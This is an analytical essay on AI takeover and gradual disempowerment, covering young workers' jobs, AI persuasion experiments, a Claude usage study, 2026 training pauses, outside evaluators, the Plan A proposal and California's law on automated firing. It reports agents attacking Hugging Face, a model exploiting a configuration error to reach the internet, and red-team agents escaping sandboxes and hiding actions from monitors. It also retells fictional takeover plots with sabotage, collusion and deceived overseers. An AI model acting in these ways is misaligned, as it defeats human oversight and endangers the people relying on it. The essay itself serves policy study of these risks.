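The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among young workers. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from their "Canaries" project that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers in general.

Remote work might explain some of this gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can be done from home. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work at home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. It would then hire fewer young people even if AI had no effect. If the gap were just as large at firms whose staff are in the office every day, remote work could not be the main cause.

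Other surveys suggest that firms respond to AI more often by skipping hires than by laying people off. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small and medium-sized firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% reported no change in their workforce. This pattern is close to Laine's story, in which school leavers can't find work while older employees keep their jobs. But 23% of the firms in the PYMNTS survey said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, a mild case of the resistance that Jedlička expects.

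The American executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to reduce employment at their businesses by 1.2% over three years, while American employees generally expect it to create jobs. Even if the executives are right, people would still be essential to nearly all of these businesses in 2029.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues use a broader measure, which covers the whole economy and has stayed at around 60%. Most of the fall in the narrower measure happened between 2000 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI chatbots can't have caused most of it. The labour share can also fall when nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. If a chipmaker's profits soar and wages stay the same, workers receive a smaller part of a larger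 total.

A continued fall would be better evidence if wages also fell in the jobs AI does best and profits rose at the firms that had automated those jobs, as well as at the firms selling the chips.

### AI against expert persuaders

Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to test how strongly AI can influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, done at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They included 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

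AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

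The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing when their partner said something false.

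In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

Most of this influence faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation with a stranger is therefore a weak way to change a culture. An AI that someone talks to every day could keep renewing its influence, but the researchers did not test that.

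The AI in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told it to. Its influence would go to whoever gave it instructions, or to the company that decided which positions it would defend, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. So the results are better evidence for Davidson's worry about a powerful minority than for a future in which everyone loses influence to AI. They are also consistent with influence becoming more evenly spread, since a small charity could afford the same AI as a large one.

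### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, which give a better idea than experiments of how people ordinarily use AI. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". Claude models rated the conversations, which protected users' privacy but meant that AI was judging AI. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

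Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, appeared to send them unchanged, and came back for the next instruction. The researchers mostly rated potential harm, because they couldn't observe users' values or their lives after the chat.

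Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases a day. The other two kinds were rarer. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written and said things like "it wasn't me". These last two percentages are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

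About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowering potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. Users in the study who showed moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. But the increase could reflect a change in who left ratings or what they talked about, because users choose which conversations to rate and may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

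Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, including those where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This is troubling because developers train models on human ratings. In a separate test, however, one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers in training did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

Sharma and colleagues measure whether a person sees the world accurately and acts on their own values, which is different from gradual disempowerment. Someone could do both and still belong to a workforce that nobody needs. The study also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. That is reasonable for one traveller, but a society in which nobody can do a job without AI would struggle to take that job back from AI.

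### AI in government decisions

Comparable figures for governments are scarce. American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which help show where officials use AI but not how often they reject its advice. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. An MP who asks an AI what to think about a bill hands over more of the job than one who asks it to improve a speech, but the finished speeches might look the same. Armies and intelligence agencies make some of the most important decisions, but keep most of their AI uses secret.

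### Telling use from loss of influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that delegation may reduce people's influence if they grow dependent on AI systems and lose practical ways to contest or replace them. None of the adoption surveys covers this dependence or loss of options, but organisations could test for both.

Suppose an AI recommends which benefit claims to approve and is wrong 2% of the time. An official who catches every mistake will accept 98% of its recommendations, and one who never reads them will accept 100%, so their acceptance rates look almost identical. "A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment" suggests sending human overseers cases that they ought to flag. If a supervisor slipped 50 obvious mistakes into the queue, the first official would catch them and the second would accept them all. A commenter on the post pointed out that oversight can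 also fail after someone spots a problem, because an organisation fears legal liability or acts too slowly. The supervisor should therefore also check whether claimants get their money.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping people with the necessary expertise. A bank could test this by having its staff assess loans without AI for a week. If they could do the work, even more slowly, the bank could still choose how much to delegate. Otherwise, it would depend on the AI even if its managers approved every loan.

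The 19% employment gap among young workers is a small change in the whole workforce, and remote work may account for part of it. The best reason to take it seriously is that people in their early twenties would now be learning the skills to do these jobs and check AI's work in the 2040s. If firms stop training them, the effect on human influence may not appear until their older colleagues retire.

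## Measures aimed at AI developers

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, so governments can influence them far more easily than the millions of firms that decide whether to hire a graduate. The remedies drawn from takeover stories mostly apply to these companies. Developers could pause training, let outsiders monitor their work, or slow down together under an agreement between governments. The first two measures had begun on a small scale by late 2026.

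### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. On 18 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks. It also moved resources into safety work, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* adds that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

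Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work isn't ready by January. Smaller research projects have continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

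In the takeover stories, stopping the use of a system inside the company matters more than stopping its training. Agent-4 sabotages research and designs its successor while it works for OpenBrain, and it could have carried on if OpenBrain had suspended training but kept using it. OpenAI's September pause would have interrupted that work, though only for 11 days, whereas Anthropic's delay would barely have affected it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues have modelled the effect of such a delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

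A pause also has to come early enough. In Clymer's story, OpenEye can still pause at the start of 2026. A few months later, U3 controls the company's data centres and has copies abroad, so OpenEye can no longer carry out a pause. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee can still slow development in October 2027. By the following spring, the officials who would have to order a slowdown are taking their advice from Agent-5.

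Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that people had noticed. A company that pauses only after an incident would have continued with Agent-4 once retraining removed the warning signs. Anthropic's delay is short, but it sets a useful precedent because nothing had gone wrong beforehand.

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The fixes should make another attack like the one on Hugging Face less likely, but the tests reveal little about a model's goals. In AI 2027, Agent-4 never tries to escape because it can achieve more by staying. A scheming system on the test team might also hide the best escape route it found.

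A short pause in training would change the gradual stories very little, because existing AI products would stay on the market. In Laine's story, for example, a company that replaces its call centre uses an existing model. Only about a fifth of American firms used AI in mid-2026, so today's systems could keep spreading for years even if nobody trained another one. A permanent halt would change the gradual stories more, because they depend on AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, which current systems can't do.

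### Making new models wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better ones. Developers already use their models this way, and Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He suggests a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version.

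Lifland estimates that if developers waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than it otherwise would, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

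Agent-4 is OpenBrain's leading system by September 2027, and it produces Agent-5 by November. A 90-day wait would have kept Agent-4 from working on Agent-5 until about December, so Agent-5 might not have arrived until February. The safety team would have had the extra months to question Agent-4 and perhaps find proof.

However, Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, which is where Agent-4 does its damage. The exemption makes sense if the model is honest, because safety researchers need good tools. To stop Agent-4, the wait would have to cover safety work too, at least until people had examined the model in some other way.

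Clymer's plot depends even more on rapid self-improvement. A waiting period would prevent this only if it applied to each small upgrade. Lifland assumes in his estimates that it does, and he calls this assumption generous.

### Letting outsiders watch

Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic's delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement and had released two models ten days before that. The blog's author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic also described one in its filings for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

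In September, Amodei had proposed a way to check such claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Every leading developer would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. It already publishes hundreds of pages of safety reports, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by Ball in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

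The first results suggest that inside access is useful. In October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review at OpenAI had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR has also started work at Anthropic, where it found that models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, UNN reports. *AI 2027* tracks this kind of figure with its progress multiplier, and it is better for someone other than the developer to report it.

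Many proposals focus on public release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, for example, would require an independent evaluation of whether a new model is safe to release, though it also calls for testing throughout development. A release check alone would miss both takeovers. U3 seizes its company's data centres while working there as a researcher, and OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public only after humans have lost control. An evaluator embedded at OpenBrain could have seen the evidence against Agent-4 as soon as the safety team did.

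Evaluators also have to inspect models often enough to keep up with new ones. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In *AI 2027*, an auditor who visited OpenBrain every January would find Agent-2 in 2027 and Agent-5 in 2028, and would miss the system that planned the takeover. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* instead suggests supervisors with access to whatever evidence the company's own safety staff rely on, including the models' written reasoning.

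On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to his own, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenBrain could probably have signed it without changing much. It keeps Agent-4 despite having a safety team, an agreement with Britain's AI safety institute and an Oversight Committee that includes the President.

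Evaluations help only if someone acts on the findings. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block training, internal use and public release, under a clearly defined procedure. Lifland agrees, but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of measuring these risks is still poor. The committee's 6–4 vote was one such call. Lifland sees more promise in limiting the computing power that developers can spend on AI research. Such a limit could apply before anyone had proved that a particular system was dangerous.

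Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to exceed a shared capability limit until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggests is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that developers train on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing this score. Companies have not agreed on such a limit.

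All of these checks look for AI systems that are insecure, dangerous or disobedient, but in Laine's story the systems mostly obey. A developer could pass every audit with an honest and secure office assistant while its customers stopped hiring beginners. Evaluators could still help a little by checking whether a company trains its chatbot to keep lonely users talking, or whether somebody has given a model a secret loyalty to a political leader. The second check would be valuable if power is likely to end up with a small human elite, as Davidson expects.

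### Plan A

The *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project published its own proposal, *AI 2040* (also called Plan A), in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes year by year what the United States and China should do, and is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describe the main steps.

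1. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop training new models.
2. They take joint control of the supply of AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge data centres that house most of them. The authors think they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.
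4. Training resumes, and developers have to publish their methods and research.
5. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, keep the AIs in heavily guarded data centres, and set them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy.

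This would remove the main reason OpenBrain gives for keeping Agent-4, which is that China is two months behind. Publishing research would help in Clymer's story, where U3 can make good safety methods look worthless because it controls every experiment at OpenEye. It couldn't do so if laboratories elsewhere were repeating the experiments. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues more generally that people could find out which practices are dangerous and stop using them.

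Plan A still relies for several years on containing AIs that may be misaligned. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and people would read their reasoning. The watchers fail in both takeover stories. In one, the copies of U3 that should report a betrayal join it, and in the other, America's and China's AIs make a secret bargain. Plan A would stop AI development at a level of capability where guards, searches and slow network connections should still contain the AIs, so its safety depends on judging that level correctly.

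It also assumes a lot about governments. Its authors stipulate that America makes good decisions while other countries follow their own interests. They expect China to agree because it shares some of America's fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. In 2025, however, the White House published a plan to win what it called a race for global dominance in AI, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). But in September 2026, the United States took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. One reader of the proposal's announcement objected that politicians would first have to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence, and that if they did, they might take over the AI companies instead.

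The deal would have to last longer than many arms agreements. The nuclear agreement with Iran began to fall apart after barely two years, although the START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for decades. The authors estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the authors remain very uncertain.

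Plan A delays superintelligence for much longer than it delays job losses, which matters for the gradual stories. Its AIs can soon do most office work, and from 2033 each citizen receives a dividend of $25,000 a year, which rises to $1.6 million by 2035. Voters and politicians rely on AI forecasters to tell them which policies would work. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, people's position would be precarious even if every AI were aligned, because they would live on payments from a state that no longer needed their work. Plan A's writers hope that trustworthy forecasters would help voters protect themselves. In Axios' *First look* (2026), they include job losses and concentrated power among their reasons for going slowly.

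### The case against slowing down

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei uses it against stopping altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", but he thinks democracies are still far enough ahead to go more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, such as chip controls.

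A lead gives a developer more time to slow down if it is longer and better guarded. OpenBrain has little room to slow down partly because Chinese spies stole Agent-2. Anthropic postponed its training partly to protect its next model from theft, so a short delay now could make a longer one possible later. Lifland thinks even a secure lead would be too short, because making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as America needed to avoid losing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter treaty. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, could leak sensitive information and would cost industry money, but argues that a race would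 be more dangerous.

Unequal economic growth could restart the rivalry between America and China even if both limited AI training. If the two economies started at the same size and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times larger after ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both sides monitor. This is one of the few measures against takeover that would also weaken the competition behind the gradual disempowerment stories.

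Slowing down would also postpone cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Astral Codex Ten expects people who want faster progress to protest loudly, but replies that Plan A could still cure cancer by 2035 and that progress under it would be faster than those people imagine even without a slowdown. That depends on AI becoming as powerful as predicted. If AI turns out to be less transformative, the delay would have smaller benefits to offset its harm.

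A longer delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover starts at 20% and halves with every three years of delay, while other catastrophes add 0.3 percentage points of risk each year. Delay then reduces the total risk for about twelve years and increases it after that. These numbers are made up, and they leave out people who die waiting for cures, but they illustrate why someone who is very worried about AI might support a delay of a decade and oppose one of a century. The benefit of delay also depends on researchers using the time well. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

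Some proposals try to avoid these drawbacks by slowing only the most dangerous research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends measures meant to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally to speed it up. Faster spread would bring people the benefits of today's systems sooner, but firms would also replace workers sooner, so a policy could reduce the risk of a takeover while bringing gradual disempowerment closer.

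The two dangers also require delays of different lengths. Two more months might be enough for a safety team to expose a system like Agent-4. But a two-month delay wouldn't affect whether a hospital trains radiologists if it expects AI to read its scans in eight years. An agreement like Plan A might persuade the hospital to keep training them, but only if the agreement delayed AI that could do their work and the hospital believed it would last.

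## Measures to keep human influence over economies and governments

To prevent gradual disempowerment, governments would have to influence the organisations that use AI as well as the few that build it. A hospital that stops training radiologists, for example, breaks no safety rule, and an inspector at an AI company would never hear about it. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may do and ways to give people more influence. "The Intelligence Curse" proposes averting catastrophes, diffusing AI widely and democratising institutions.

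### Limits on AI decisions and property

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI's ownership of assets and participation in markets. Drago and Laine want to ban AI systems completely from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards or serving as senior executives. They accept this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in law before AI is good enough for companies to try any of these things.

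A ban on AI systems owning property would deal with those in Laine's story that earn enough to pay for their own servers. It would do much less about owners like those Mowshowitz describes, who keep their shares but let AI make the decisions. The ban on AI executives has the same weakness, because a company could appoint a person who announces the AI's decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to give people an income and partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. The subsidies could become very expensive. In Drago and Laine's example of an office firm, an AI does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year and saves at least 80%, so the employee costs at least $50,000. A subsidy of $40,000 would make the employee as cheap as the AI. If the AI's price fell to $1,000, the state would have to pay $49,000, nearly the whole salary, or more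 if the AI did better work. That might be worthwhile for radiologists who can check an AI's scans, but it is hard to imagine for every office job.

Drago and Laine suggest a public wealth fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and pay citizens a set share. Like other forms of redistribution, the fund would leave people more dependent on the state.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies often give up something valuable by following such rules, and the more they give up, the more they gain by evading them. Suppose obeying a rule costs a firm V per decision, and a firm that breaks it pays a fine F with probability c. Breaking the rule is profitable whenever V is greater than cF. As AI improves, requiring a human to make the decision sacrifices more speed and quality, so V rises, and a fine that worked in 2027 may be too small in 2035.

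Governments face a similar temptation. If only some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries whose citizens have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think these measures depend on international coordination. Temporary measures could still give people time to find better solutions. For example, if a rule kept hospitals training radiologists for another decade, people would still be able to take that work back from AI.

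### Giving people more influence

Other proposals would help people keep up with AI instead of holding it back. An AI delegate would argue for a person's interests at the speed of the other AIs it dealt with. Drago and Laine want developers to align models in detail to each user, not to general human values or a company's policy. Each person's agents would do business and earn them an income, which the state would tax. Politicians could also question models of their voters and learn far more than they could from a poll.

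A delegate can use only the influence its owner has, so even an honest one couldn't change the tax authority's priorities. The income is doubtful too, because competition might push AI earnings down to the cost of running the systems, as Davidson pointed out. Drago and Laine expect each user's taste and local knowledge to make her agents worth more. That may be true of a restaurant owner who knows her regulars, but many people know little of commercial value that a company's AI couldn't learn.

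Kulveit and colleagues call for faster and more representative democratic processes, and Drago and Laine want faster courts and legislatures. Otherwise, a president with AI staff could act long before a court held a hearing, and so govern in effect unchecked. Drago and Laine also propose reforming campaign finance and using AI to track which companies lobbied for a bill. These reforms seem sensible whatever happens with AI.

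However, Kulveit and colleagues are unsure that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If AI companions changed what millions of people believed, a government that followed public opinion within days would give them little time to reconsider.

Kulveit and colleagues also want AI systems, or at least their output, to remain understandable, so that people can deal with law and science on their own. Their most ambitious proposal is research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values and choice in a civilisation of interacting people and AIs. They concede that nobody has a compelling picture of such a civilisation. 80,000 Hours is also unsure which interventions are best and recommends more research. That is reasonable advice, but the research will protect people only once someone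 turns it into rules.

### California's law on automated firing

California has already passed a law requiring human involvement in some decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It restricts automated decision systems, which include AI and simpler software that scores workers or recommends what to do about them. Such software is common in the US, where 90% of managers said they had at least one tool for automated management, compared with 40% in Japan, according to an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

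The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the system's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used.

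CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the law covers public and private employers of any size. It protects only employees. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions also protected gig workers whose apps lock them out, and one let workers sue for damages, but legislators dropped both provisions. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The law exempts automated systems that employers reasonably need to meet federal requirements for aircraft, space or defence work.

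A manager who clicked "approve" without looking at anything would probably not satisfy the law. To corroborate a decision, the manager has to check it against information such as a personnel file, samples of work or witness interviews, but this can be the same data the system used. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that reviewers must provide their own evidence, but the law's text does not require that. An earlier version required an independent investigation, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law does not.

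Whether a reviewer checks more than the software's data could decide whether someone keeps her job. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer has to drop the flag. A reviewer who looked only at the time cards would find the same absences and might confirm the mistake. The law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of whoever wants the employee fired. It also doesn't require employers to test their reviewers with planted errors.

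An employer might also avoid the review by claiming that it relied on the system only in part. The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) expects litigation over the term. However, once someone shows that an employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules, which gives it a reason to keep records. But this clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording that probably survives from the gig-worker version, and employers may argue that it doesn't apply to ordinary firings.

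The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $150 in staff time and a nominal sign-off costs nothing, an employer that feared only this penalty would save money by skipping proper reviews whenever the chance of getting caught was below 30%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal costs, so a large employer risks losing more than the penalty. A nominal sign-off seems to break the law, but a quick look at the system's own data might not, and the state's Labor Commissioner would struggle to tell the two apart.

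The law's history fits Kulveit and colleagues' warning about rules that require giving up something valuable. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He objected to its "overly broad restrictions" and said one of them could prevent companies from using automated tools to reward high performers, according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). The narrower bill passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

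Even with perfect enforcement, a manager could decide, after careful thought, to replace her whole department with AI. A companion law, SB 951, at least makes such decisions easier to see. From January 2027, employers that already must announce mass layoffs will also have to disclose when automation is wholly or substantially the cause, which functions they are automating and what type of technology they are using. California will publish summaries, and researchers should learn more about displacement from these than from surveys that cover only whether a firm uses AI.

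### Which remedies would matter in a takeover

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains power largely by advising people who already have it. Keeping people in military and government roles would remove some of its best ways to gain influence, but requiring human approval wouldn't be enough. The president, commanders and committee members who help Agent-5 are all human, and they make bad decisions because so much of their information comes from the AI. A useful rule would require enough human analysts and staff officers to check, without AI, a claim that China was building terrifying new weapons.

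Governments would find this rule especially hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to give states particularly strong reasons to adopt AI early, so armed forces would be the most tempted to evade a limit. A defence exemption like California's would defeat the rule's purpose. The rule would also do little against Clymer's U3, which starts its war with a faked order, and better ways of confirming orders would help more there.

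Taxes and redistribution would not slow Consensus-1 or U3. In the race ending, many people live on a luxurious basic income by 2029, and Consensus-1 still kills them. A ban on AIs owning property would barely hinder U3, which makes part of its money from scams and wouldn't obey the ban.

AI delegates could make a takeover easier. If everyone's delegate ran on a copy of Agent-5, Agent-5 would advise every voter as well as every senator. To avoid this, the delegates would have to run on a model that people had independent reasons to trust, and nobody in the race ending knows how to build one.

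Faster democratic institutions might have helped in the two months between the leaked memo and the probable loss of human control. A legislature that could order an outside investigation of Agent-4 within a week would have had a real chance of finding proof, as long as it didn't rely on OpenBrain's AI to move that fast.

### Where the two agendas conflict

People who fear a takeover might reasonably want a single supervised AI project, like the one in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, because one project is easier to inspect than twenty and has no domestic competitor to race. But the superintelligence in that ending serves a small committee with no domestic rival.

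Drago and Laine oppose this kind of centralisation. Whoever controlled AI that could replace human labour would also control economic production, and they doubt that anyone would later give up so much power. They cite the Soviet Union, where Marxist-Leninist theory called for a temporary dictatorship, after which the state would wither away. Stalin instead used the state's power for some of the most brutal policies in history.

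They also object to pauses, because enforcing one would concentrate power. That seems too sweeping, since OpenAI paused its own training without any new authority, and under Plan A rival governments would inspect each other's data centres, so neither would have sole control.

Drago and Laine expect governments to centralise AI after a disaster. They predict dramatic changes in policy if an AI, or a terrorist using one, caused a major catastrophe, but no change after a small incident that looked like a malfunction. They therefore want governments to fund the rapid development of defences, as the American programme Operation Warp Speed did for COVID-19 vaccines. These defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, disinfecting air with ultraviolet light and rewriting old software to make it secure. Good defences would serve both agendas, because they would make an AI's attack harder and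 give governments fewer emergencies to justify taking control.

They disagree more about spreading capable AI widely. This would reduce dependence on any one developer, and Drago and Laine argue that a rogue AI would make slower progress against a more capable world, though they acknowledge that this depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If a system could become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, as U3 does, the priority would be to prevent anyone from creating it, which would be harder if more developers were able to.

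Wider access also has mixed effects on gradual disempowerment. If an AI that can replace a skilled worker costs $20,000 a year, a company can afford it but many individuals can't, so Drago and Laine want prices to fall quickly. Lower prices would help small businesses compete with large ones, but they would also give every employer a stronger reason to replace staff and make it harder to keep them while competitors replaced theirs.

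Drago and Laine argue that developers should build tools that need a person to direct them, instead of agents that work alone. But if a tool lets one accountant do the work of four, a firm with the same amount of work needs only a quarter of its accountants. Drago and Laine want to prolong the period in which people are useful, so that more people own part of the AI economy when that period ends.

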